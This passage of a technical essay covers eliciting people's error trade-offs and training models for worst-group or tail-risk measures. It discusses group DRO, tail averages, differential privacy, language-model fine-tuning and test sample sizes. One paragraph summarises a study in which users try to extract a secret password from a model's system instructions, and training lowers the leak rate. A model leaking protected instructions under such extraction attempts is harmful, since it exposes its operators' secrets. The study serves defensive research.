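Such experiments cannot show that the chosen rule is right. Students who risk part of an experimental payment may choose differently from patients who risk a missed tumour, and a majority's choice does not mean that the patient has consented. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers point out that they studied a single harvesting scenario and that results may vary with the application and the culture. They say that how to decide fairly which values to build into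 technology remains an open question.

### Inferring trade-offs from comparisons

Few people can say what α they favour, or how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. *Metric elicitation* infers such trade-offs from easier questions. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, developed the method for models that give yes-or-no answers. For cancer screening, it works as follows:

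1. A developer trains a model to estimate each patient's probability of cancer. Flagging everyone above some cut-off turns the estimates into a classifier, and varying the cut-off from 0 to 100% gives a whole range of classifiers.
2. A person sees two of these side by side, with the number of patients each one flags correctly, flags wrongly, clears correctly and clears wrongly. The person says which is better.
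3. After four such comparisons among five evenly spaced cut-offs, a program discards the half of the range that the answers rule out. It then repeats the process on the remaining half.
4. When the range is narrow enough, the program takes its midpoint as the preferred cut-off and converts it into a trade-off. A cut-off of 10% means that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The conversion in the last step uses the earlier formula 1/(1 + m) in reverse. Narrowing the range from 100 percentage points to less than 5 takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons, and each further round halves the range. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with fundamentally fewer questions. In their tests on simulated users with known weights, this method recovered all eight pairs of weights to within 0.01.

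Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) later tried the method on ten real people, using data from 699 breast tumours, in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. All ten thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their answers implied that it was between about 1.8 and 31 times as bad, with six of the ten between 6 and 7. Each person then made 15 more comparisons. The inferred trade-offs predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten.

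This is encouraging, but Ali and colleagues had no baseline to compare it with. Since all the participants cared more about missed cancers, always choosing the classifier that missed fewer might have predicted many of the same answers. The participants were 25 to 28 years old, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare.

The method assumes fixed weights for good and bad results, so it will misrepresent anyone who judges models by whichever group does worst. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to more flexible formulas that include fairness between groups, but its study with people was also preliminary, with ten participants.

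The problem is worse when people compare single decisions instead of whole models. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves that such comparisons can miss a concern for equality completely. Suppose a rule must give each of two identical goods to Ann or Bob. Someone who mainly wants them to have one each is asked who should get the first. Their preference depends on who gets the second, which the question leaves out. Equality favours Ann in half of the possible situations and Bob in the other half, so it has no effect on the answer.

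Suppose that this person gives a weight of 95% to equality and 5% to helping relatives, and that Ann is a relative. Every answer will favour Ann, so a program that learns from the answers will give her both goods. By the person's own weights, giving Ann both goods scores 0.05, while giving one good to each person scores 0.975. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Comparing whole models avoids the problem only if the person can see how the results affect different people.

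Flanigan and Si also examined what happens when people have to answer although they are torn. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney. They then simulated people who, when undecided, tossed a coin, followed their most important concern, or favoured whoever was most like themselves. The decisions a program learned from these answers lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case, so whether forced answers do much damage depends on which measure is used.

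Letting the simulated people say that they couldn't decide made learning much faster. In one setting, 25 questions cut the average loss to 0.03%, compared with 1.2% when they had to choose. The simulation assumes that people report indecision honestly, but real participants might use the option to avoid thinking.

### Whose trade-offs count

Anyone using a method for finding people's trade-offs must still choose whom to ask. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) suggests an expert, a group of experts or the entire population of users. A retailer that bears all the losses from its own sales forecasts can decide for itself. If other people will bear the losses, they have the strongest claim to a say, but a developer may not know who they are. Developers know most about how a model fails but have an interest in selling it. Buyers know how they will use it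 but may pass its losses on to customers or patients. A regulator can represent people whom nobody has consulted, though it may have to set one limit for many different uses.

These strengths suggest dividing the work so that developers report the losses and who bears them, while patients' representatives or a regulator set the trade-offs and limits before seeing which model those choices would favour. Developers would still make some value judgements, such as which data to collect, but outsiders could identify and challenge more of them.

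The representatives will probably disagree. Suppose a clinic has to use one cut-off for the ten people in the breast cancer study. The average of their preferred cut-offs is 15.5%, the median is 13.3%, and the most cautious is 3.1%. Choosing among these is again a choice between the average, a quantile and the worst case, but for people's values instead of a model's losses. The clinic can still check how much the choice matters by counting the patients whose estimated risk falls between the cut-offs. If there are few between 13.3% and 15.5%, it need not spend long choosing between the average and the median. It should spend its time on the patients between 3.1% and 13.3%, whom the most cautious participants would flag and most of the others would not.

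## Whether training for a measure improves it on new data

If no existing model meets a panel's limit on worst-group loss, the developer can train a new one to minimise that loss instead of the average. In some experiments this has raised the worst group's accuracy on new data by more than 40 percentage points, and in others it has made almost no difference. The result depends on the loss function, how closely the model fits its training data, and how the developer picks the final version.

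### How the measure changes the weights

At each training step, an algorithm multiplies every case's gradient by a weight that the measure determines, then adjusts the model using the sum.

| Training objective | Weight on case i out of n |
|---|---|
| Average (ERM) | 1/n |
| Tail average | 1/(αn) for the worst αn cases, 0 for the rest |
| Tilted loss | exp(γℓᵢ) / [exp(γℓ₁) + … + exp(γℓₙ)] |
| Worst-group loss | λ_g/n_g for a case in group g |

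In the last row, n_g is the number of training cases in group g, and λ_g is the group's current weight. The group weights add up to 1.

If Model C has a loss of 40 on one case and 1 on each of the other 99 during training, ERM gives the bad case 1% of the weight, and the average of the worst 10% gives it 10%. The tilted loss gives it 33% at γ = 0.1 and 96% at γ = 0.2, so a small change in γ can make a training step depend almost entirely on one case.

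Training for worst-group loss is called *group DRO*. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gradually change the weight given to each group, rather than using the simplest version, which would train only on whichever group is currently worst. Their algorithm multiplies a group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the loss on a case from that group and η sets the speed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. Updating both groups once moves the weights to 40% and 60%. Ten such updates would move them to 2% and 98% if the losses stayed the same, but normally the second group's loss falls as its weight grows.

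Sagawa and colleagues found that gradual updates made training more stable and added less than 5% to its running time. They also proved that, for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof is only a reason to expect the method to work for them.

The weights must change during training because fixed ones may not lead to the right model, just as no fixed weights could put Model F ahead of both D and E. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example with a single adjustable model and two cases. The best setting has a worst loss of 0.6, but training with any fixed weights ends at a setting with a worst loss of 1.0.

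### What small batches miss

Training on small random batches works well for the mean, because the batch means average out to the mean over all the data. Batch estimates of the tail average are too low on average. Model A has a loss of 10 on ten of its hundred cases and 0 on the rest, so the average of its worst 10% is 10. In a batch of ten, the worst 10% is a single case. About a third of these batches contain none of the bad cases and give an estimate of 0, so the estimates average only 6.7. With batches of 50, they average 8.8.

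The error comes from choosing the best threshold θ separately for each batch. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes the lowest total over all thresholds, so doing this batch by batch makes the result too low on average. Carrying one threshold from batch to batch and adjusting it along with the model fixes this. If α is 0.1 and three cases in a batch of ten exceed θ, the threshold is too low and the algorithm raises it.

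This removes the bias for any given threshold, but not the noise. With α = 0.01 and a batch of 200, only about two cases affect the model at each step.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the remedy to language models, using a small neural network to predict the threshold from the prompt and α. At the same α, this learned threshold gave better results in most comparisons than an earlier method that sampled several answers, ranked them and trained on the lowest-scoring ones. The paper also shows that the error in the estimated gradient is of order 1/(BN) + 1/B for B prompts and N answers per prompt, so sampling more answers to the same prompts cannot remove it.

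### When every measure picks the same classifier

With right-or-wrong scoring, a classifier's average loss is its error rate, p. If p is no more than α, the worst fraction α of cases includes every error and some right answers, so the tail average is p/α. If p is larger, that fraction consists entirely of errors. Therefore

tail average = min(1, p/α).

With α = 0.1, error rates of 4% and 6% give tail averages of 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.03, both give 1. The classifier with the fewest errors always has the lowest tail average, or ties for it, so minimising the tail average has no advantage over minimising errors. Holland calls this *criterion collapse*.

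*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) had already proved a similar result for a common kind of DRO, in which an opponent may reweight individual training cases as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the old one. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proved it for the tail average, and Holland extended it to quantiles, the tilted loss and other measures. So a developer who trains ten versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the lowest tail average of errors has kept the most accurate version, or one that ties with it.

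Developers train on a smoother loss than right or wrong, but ERM and the tilted loss can still produce the same labels. Suppose that among photographs with a certain appearance, 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A flexible model trained with ERM assigns a 70% probability to "cat". Trained with the tilted loss at γ = 1, it assigns 60%, because the dogs have higher losses and so get extra weight. Both models label every one of these photographs a cat. If the model assigned 50%, cats and dogs would have equal losses and equal weights, and the larger number of cats would still push the model towards "cat".

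Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the model can represent any function and the developer knows the true distribution. DRO then leads to the labels that are best for the training distribution, even though it is meant to prepare the model for a different one. Holland proves a related result for measures that give every case some weight, such as the tilted loss. The tail average is an exception because it gives no weight to cases below its threshold. Training on it does not push the model to label those cases correctly, so the model can make more errors than necessary.

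For two-class problems with real models and limited data, Hu and colleagues show that any solution where DRO training settles is one where ordinary training could also settle with a *steeper* loss, which grows faster for badly wrong predictions. In classification, the steeper loss mostly makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting quantities such as temperatures, where the developer can use the same graded loss for training and evaluation. A steeper loss may then make the model more robust by the measure used in evaluation, although outliers remain a danger.

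When a model is too simple to fit every case, training it for different measures can make it behave quite differently. Holland gives an example with only two candidate classifiers, where 95% of cases are ordinary and 5% are outliers. The first classifier gets the ordinary cases right, with a loss of 0.13, and the outliers wrong, with a loss of 4.02. The second gets the ordinary cases wrong, with a loss of 2.13, and the outliers right, with a loss of 0.02. The first has the lower average loss, 0.32 against 2.02. But the second has the lower average loss over the worst 5% of cases, 2.13 against 4.02, so training for that measure would select a classifier that is wrong 95% of the time.

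One way to avoid collapse is to make the losses graded. *Boosted CVaR Classification* uses several weighted classifiers, and the loss on a case is the weighted share of them that get it wrong. Suppose three equally weighted classifiers each fail on 10% of cases. If they all fail on the same cases, the average loss over the worst 10% is 1. If no two fail on the same case, it is 1/3, although the mean is 10% both times. Another way is to let the opponent reweight only whole categories rather than individual cases, as Hu and colleagues and group DRO do. The measures can then disagree even when losses are right-or-wrong. For example, Model F has a lower worst-group loss than Model D but makes more errors overall.

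### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Group DRO has a different problem with large neural networks, which can often fit every training case. If every training loss is close to zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are too, so neither can be reduced much further.

Sagawa and colleagues studied this on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually works:

- **Waterbirds.** The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land.
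- **CelebA.** The model must tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.
- **MultiNLI.** The model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The smallest group, in which a sentence with such a word follows from the other, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

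They trained models with standard settings and with stronger *regularisation*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One form penalises large parameter values, and another stops training early. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

| Task and setting | ERM, training data | ERM, new data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
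| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

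With standard settings, ERM and group DRO are both nearly perfect on the worst group in training and much worse on it in new data. A regularised model cannot memorise all the training data, so it makes some errors there. ERM makes them mostly on the rare groups, which have little effect on the average, and its worst-group accuracy on the two photograph tasks drops even further. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly, and its results carry over to new data.

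Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM without strong regularisation. But in their own Waterbirds experiment, group DRO scored 76.9% without it, against 60.0% for ERM. On MultiNLI, the strong penalty didn't help and only early stopping did.

Small groups remain easier to overfit even in a regularised model. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by experiment. This gives small groups more weight than their training losses alone would. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only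 about one point.

### Balancing the data and choosing the final version

A simpler method still minimises the average but draws training cases from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with ERM and group DRO. For each method, they kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are cases set aside for choosing between versions. Each entry below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

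| Task | ERM | Balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Balancing achieves most of group DRO's gain on the two photograph tasks. On MultiNLI, balancing does worse than ERM because groups of equal size are not equally hard, and only group DRO adjusts the group weights based on the losses.

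Group DRO lowers average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by between 11 and 41 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on who will use the model. Suppose ERM's worst group on Waterbirds is the smallest one, waterbirds on land, which makes up about 1% of the training photographs. If that group made up more than about 12% of the photographs the model is used on, and the other groups kept their relative proportions, group DRO would also be more accurate than ERM on average.

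Idrissi and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that balancing classes or groups matched specialised methods on worst-group accuracy. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing the final version of a model than for training it. This helps developers who can afford to label a few thousand validation cases but not the whole training set.

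Selecting the final model by one measure can also cancel the effect of training for another. Holland trained image classifiers on four standard datasets with several objectives, tried ten settings of each, and kept the setting with the best average accuracy on validation data. For the tilted loss, the selected setting in every trial was γ = 0, which is ordinary ERM. Accuracy on new data was essentially the same for all the objectives. A developer who trains for the tail but selects for the average may therefore end up with the same model as ERM would produce.

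### Training without group labels

Sometimes developers have no group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues studied such a case in *Fairness without demographics in repeated loss minimization* (2018), where people stop using a system that serves them badly. Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 users with one accent and 100 with another. Each month it fails 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, and those users leave. After three months, about 772 and 34 users remain. The second group's share has fallen from 10% to about 4%, so retraining on current users gives it even less weight. The average failure rate has improved from 7.5% to 6.1%, although the recogniser works no better for either group.

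Hashimoto and colleagues trained with a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) measure closely related to the tail average. Both measures limit the loss of every group above a chosen size. But they give more weight to cases with high losses, and some of those cases are errors in the data. If 1% of the labels are wrong and all of those cases fall in the worst 5%, training on the average loss of that 5% gives them a fifth of the weight instead of a hundredth.

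Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained models on COMPAS, a dataset on whether people who had been arrested went on to reoffend, and measured accuracy for men, women, white people and people of other races. Training for the tail average or the related measure gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than training for the average loss (ERM). Both accuracies fluctuated during training, even though the losses fell steadily.

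Zhai and colleagues then removed the training cases that ordinary models fitted worst, 200 at a time, until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. After that, the tail methods performed well and were stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got slightly worse and the tail methods got much worse.

The paper's remedy, also called DORO, discards the small fraction of each batch with the highest losses, then trains on the worst of what is left. In the paper's COMPAS experiment, this improved both performance and stability. But a high loss does not show whether a case is a mistake in the data or a person the model serves badly. If DORO discarded the worst 1% of Model C's cases, the tail average would fall from 4.9 to 1, whether or not the loss of 40 was real. Someone has to look at a sample of the discarded cases to tell data errors from real failures.

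### Groups that cannot improve

Group DRO can also put most of its weight on a group whose loss can barely be reduced. Suppose one group of patients has had only a blood test, and another has also had a scan. The first group's loss is 0.60, but no model could get it below 0.58 from a blood test alone. The second group's loss is 0.40 and could fall to 0.10. Group DRO puts most of its weight on the first group, where the loss can fall by at most 0.02, and little on the second, where it could fall by 0.30.

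In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) apply minimax regret to groups of patients instead. They call a group's regret its *excess loss*, which is 0.02 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. Using excess loss in place of loss would make no difference under ERM, because subtracting a constant from each group's loss doesn't change which model is best.

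Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training small separate models for each group and testing them on patients left out of training. If the estimate is too high, the group seems to have less room for improvement than it does and gets too little weight. Konti and colleagues therefore lower each estimate by a margin of error, which is wider for groups with fewer patients.

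On three medical datasets, the method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss by up to 95% compared with existing methods. Not all of the improvement comes from the new objective, because the method also shares what it learns across groups with different tests. Excess loss is also a poor guide to which patients get poor predictions. It can be zero for patients whose tests provide almost no information about their illness, so a hospital deciding whom to send for a scan should look at the ordinary loss.

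### When privacy limits each case's influence

Privacy protection can conflict with group weights. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about whether a particular person's data was used to train it. The standard training method, DP-SGD, shortens any gradient above a maximum length (clipping) and then adds random noise. Group DRO, however, relies on enlarging the gradients of cases in small, badly served groups.

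Suppose a group has 1% of the training cases and should receive half of the total weight. The algorithm then has to multiply each of the group's gradients by 50. If a gradient has length 0.1 and the maximum length is 1, clipping cuts the multiplied gradient's length from 5 to 1, so the multiplier is effectively 10.

Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) avoid this problem in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* by drawing more cases from the groups that need more weight. Their method, ASC, also adjusts the maximum gradient length for each group to keep the privacy guarantee the same. They compared it with DP-SGD and with a version that multiplies the losses by group weights before clipping. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data, in per cent.

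| Dataset | DP-SGD | Weighted losses | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with one digit rare | 20.4 | 62.8 | 75.2 |
| CelebA | 16.7 | 28.3 | 64.4 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.9 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

The CelebA figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because the model here predicts sex instead of hair colour. On the fraud data, DP-SGD labelled nearly every account honest, and even a poor attempt at group weighting did much better.

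Cairney-Leeming and colleagues report that ASC does not reduce average accuracy, but their average counts every group equally. Nearly all bank accounts are honest, so a model that labels every account honest scores only about 50% on this average while being right about almost all customers. We therefore can't tell from their figures how much accuracy the ordinary customer loses. Their privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label but not the person's group, which may be the most sensitive fact. Every method did poorly under the strictest privacy settings they tried.

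### Language models and agents

Developers often fine-tune a language model by sampling answers, scoring them with a second model that imitates human preferences, and training the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. The usual objective is the average score, but an earlier method uses the average over the worst fraction α of answers to each prompt. Liu and colleagues trained models at one value of α and tested them at others. Below, a higher safety score means safer answers, and toxicity runs from 0 to 1, with lower values being better.

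| Share of answers in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Worst 30% | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| Worst 70% | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.238 | 0.084 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.292 | 0.094 |

Training on a smaller share of the worst answers greatly improved the average over the worst 20% and barely worsened the average over the worst 80%, which is close to an ordinary average. On a third task, writing positive film reviews, there appeared to be a trade-off on average, but results varied too much between runs to be sure.

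These results are encouraging, but they come from a model with only 70 million parameters. The same model scored the answers in training and in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning that scorer's quirks. The measure also takes the tail of the answers to each prompt and then averages across prompts, so a rare prompt that always leads to terrible answers gets no more weight than any other.

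Liu and colleagues' contribution is a single model that takes α as an input, so users can set it after training. Over the worst 20% of answers, its safety score was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained separately at that level. If this works for larger models, a hospital and a novelist could use the same model with different values of α.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used group DRO to teach language models mathematics. They grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them in eight attempts, so they didn't need group labels. They gave exponentially more weight to groups with higher average losses. In a small preliminary study, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% under standard training to 39.6%.

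In the main experiments, average success rose too, on all six sets of benchmark questions and at all three model sizes, though in one case by only 0.05 points. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 56.3% to 63.7%. The training method may explain why there was no trade-off. It compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, however much weight they get. Moving weight away from the problems it always solves therefore does little harm.

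The change of measure may not be the main cause of the gain. Panaganti and colleagues also tried giving some groups of problems more attempts without changing the weights, keeping the total number of attempts the same. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's figure to 62.3%, almost as much as the new weights did. They report each run at its best point, which could overstate the results of any of the methods.

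*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) compares training AI agents to lower risk directly with training them so that the worst failure in a large deployment is easier to forecast from a small test. In its main experiment with a language model, the system's instructions contain a secret password and users try to extract it. Training used 33 passwords, and testing used seven others. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak on the new passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training for accurate forecasts also cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training to lower risk cut it by a factor of less than 6.

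The other main experiment had an agent cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, which were rare in both training and testing. Ordinary training for a higher average return reduced the largest regret on new grids by a factor of 2.6 and raised the average return by 18%. Training for accurate forecasts reduced the largest regret by a factor of 3.5 and raised the average return by 27%. As with the mathematics problems, improving results on rare, hard cases did not lower the average.

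Training only for predictability is dangerous, because a model that always fails is easy to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum normally block any part of a training step that would raise a risk score. In one experiment, they removed this safeguard and kept the same cases in the simulated test and deployment throughout. The squared forecast error still fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

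Schwarzer and Niekum had more difficulty with real prompts. They took toxic ones from a public collection of chats and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In their first attempts, both kinds of training ruined the models' replies, because a penalty meant to keep each model close to its original behaviour applied at the wrong point in the output. A gentler version with the penalty in the right place left the replies normal, cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The new sets were of the same kind as those in training, so these results do not show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

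In the password experiment, the risk score covered only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, including 170 where it did so only after the first fragment. Neither trained version leaked it in any reply.

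## How much data each measure needs

In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, neither retrained model leaked the password in 8,064 replies. A model that leaked it once in 10,000 replies would have a 45% chance of passing the same test, so the result does not show that the models never leak, but it does limit how often they do. If a model leaks with probability p and its replies are independent, the chance of n replies without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 8,064 replies, 3/n is about one in 2,700, so the test rules out higher leak rates with 95% confidence.

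By the same rule, it takes about 300,000 runs without a failure to rule out failure rates above one in 100,000. Estimating such a rate precisely takes far more runs. The standard error of an observed failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure rate and n is the number of runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs.

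### The average

For losses between 0 and 1, the average needs relatively little data. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) reviews a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true mean is at most the sample mean of n cases plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.039 for 1,000 cases and 0.01 for 15,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% while keeping the same margin takes only 4.6 times as many cases.

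If the losses have no upper limit, the sample mean can be badly wrong. Suppose a model has a loss of 100,000 on one case in a million and 0 on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.1, and the standard deviation σ is about 100. A test of 1,000 cases has about one chance in a thousand of including a large loss, and the sample mean is then at least 100, a thousand times the true mean. If we know only σ, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the error on n cases is at most σ/√(δn) with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this bound is 100, and the error in the example can be almost that large. Keeping the same bound while making δ a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as many cases.

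The *median of means* fixes this. It splits the cases at random into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages, so one enormous loss affects only one block's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with a probability of at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ) therefore keeps the error to at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The table shows how many cases guarantee an error below a tenth of σ with that probability.

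| Accepted chance of a larger error | Sample mean | Median of means |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 22,100 |
| One in a million | 100 million | 44,200 |

At 95% confidence, the ordinary mean has a better guarantee than the median of means, which also tends to come out too low when large losses are rare. If we divide model C's hundred cases into ten blocks of ten, nine blocks average 1 and the other averages 4.9, so the median of means is 1, while the true mean is 1.39. Someone who chose the average because it counts rare, severe losses needs blocks large enough that most contain such a loss. For model C, that means at least 69 cases per block.

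### Quantiles

A developer can put an upper limit on a quantile without knowing anything about the size or spread of the losses. Each independent loss has at most a 95% chance of falling below the 95% quantile, so the chance that 59 of them all do is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the largest of 59 losses is at least as high as the 95% quantile. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for leaks, but it counts losses at or above the quantile instead. The same confidence requires 299 losses for the 99% quantile and 2,995 for the 99.9% quantile.

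The largest of 59 losses can be a limit far above the 95% quantile. Model C's 95% quantile is 1, but 59 random cases have a 45% chance of including its loss of 40. With more cases, the developer can use a lower-ranked loss as the limit, such as the second largest of 93 or the 39th largest of 1,000. For model C, the 39th largest is almost certain to be 1.

Comparing models also raises the number of cases needed. A developer who tests 20 models and wants all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence can allow each limit only a 0.25% chance of failing. Each model then needs 117 cases instead of 59 for its largest loss to be a valid limit.

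These limits apply to a quantile chosen in advance, but a buyer or regulator may later ask about a different measure. Snell and colleagues allow for this by bounding the whole loss distribution. Their method, quantile risk control, sorts the test losses and calculates, for each one, the minimum share of future losses that will be no larger. These shares depend on the number of cases and the confidence level but not on the shape of the distribution, and they all hold together with the stated confidence. The method then assumes that future losses are as large as the shares allow, which gives an upper limit on every quantile at once and therefore on any weighted average of quantiles, such as the mean or the tail average. Limits on the mean and the tail average also require a known maximum loss, because the method assigns that value to any future losses that may exceed the largest test loss.

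Snell and colleagues tested this method and several narrower ones on a model that lists the objects in photographs, and compared the guaranteed limits with the losses on new data. The table gives the tightest limit from any of these methods.

| Measure | Guaranteed limit | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| High quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.419 | 0.207 |

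The limit is 15% too high for the mean, about a quarter too high for the quantile and twice the actual value for the tail average. Leaving the choice of measure open also makes the limit looser. A version of quantile risk control that covers every measure gave a limit of 0.088 on the mean, while the best limit came from a method made for the mean. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also finds that quantile risk control often overestimates risk. A developer who uses such limits to tune a model may make its predictions more cautious, and less informative, than necessary.

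### Tail averages

With 1,000 test cases and α = 1%, the tail average is the mean of the ten largest losses. We can estimate its error with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. At most a fraction α of losses exceed the threshold θ, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the excess is at most √α. Averaging over n cases divides this by √n, and the formula then divides by α, which gives an error of at most about 1/√(αn). For α = 5%, the tail average may therefore need 20 times as many cases as the mean for the same precision.

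*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) proves a bound of this kind that still holds when the developer uses the same data to choose the model. Its main term is proportional to √(T × K/(αn)), where T is the tail average on the training data and K grows as the data move the developer further from an initial choice of models. If T is 0.04 instead of 1, this term is a fifth as large. Soma and Yoshida also prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n when a model learns from a stream of cases, but their bound grows as 1/α. Halving α therefore means the developer needs four times as many cases for the same guarantee, rather than twice as many.

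People often choose the tail average because they fear enormous losses, but such losses also make it harder to estimate. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of L^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1, where L is the loss. Losses need not have a maximum, and a smaller λ allows more extreme ones. At a fixed confidence level, the error with n cases then shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ))/α. Halving the error takes four times as many cases if λ is 1, eight times if λ is 1/2, and 32 times if λ is 1/4. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

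When cases depend on each other, each one counts for less. Mulumudi and colleagues show that if the dependence fades exponentially with time, n cases count as roughly n/ln n independent ones. Ten thousand successive readings would count as about 1,100. This result does not cover dependence that persists, such as a fault shared by every forecast a model makes.

A few corrupted cases cause further trouble because they may have the largest losses. Mulumudi and colleagues propose capping extreme losses and then taking a median of means, but they acknowledge that this is practical only for models with few parameters. They also construct an example in which one of two models has a lower true tail average, but replacing a single test case can reverse the choice between them. The chance of this falls only slowly as the number of test cases grows.

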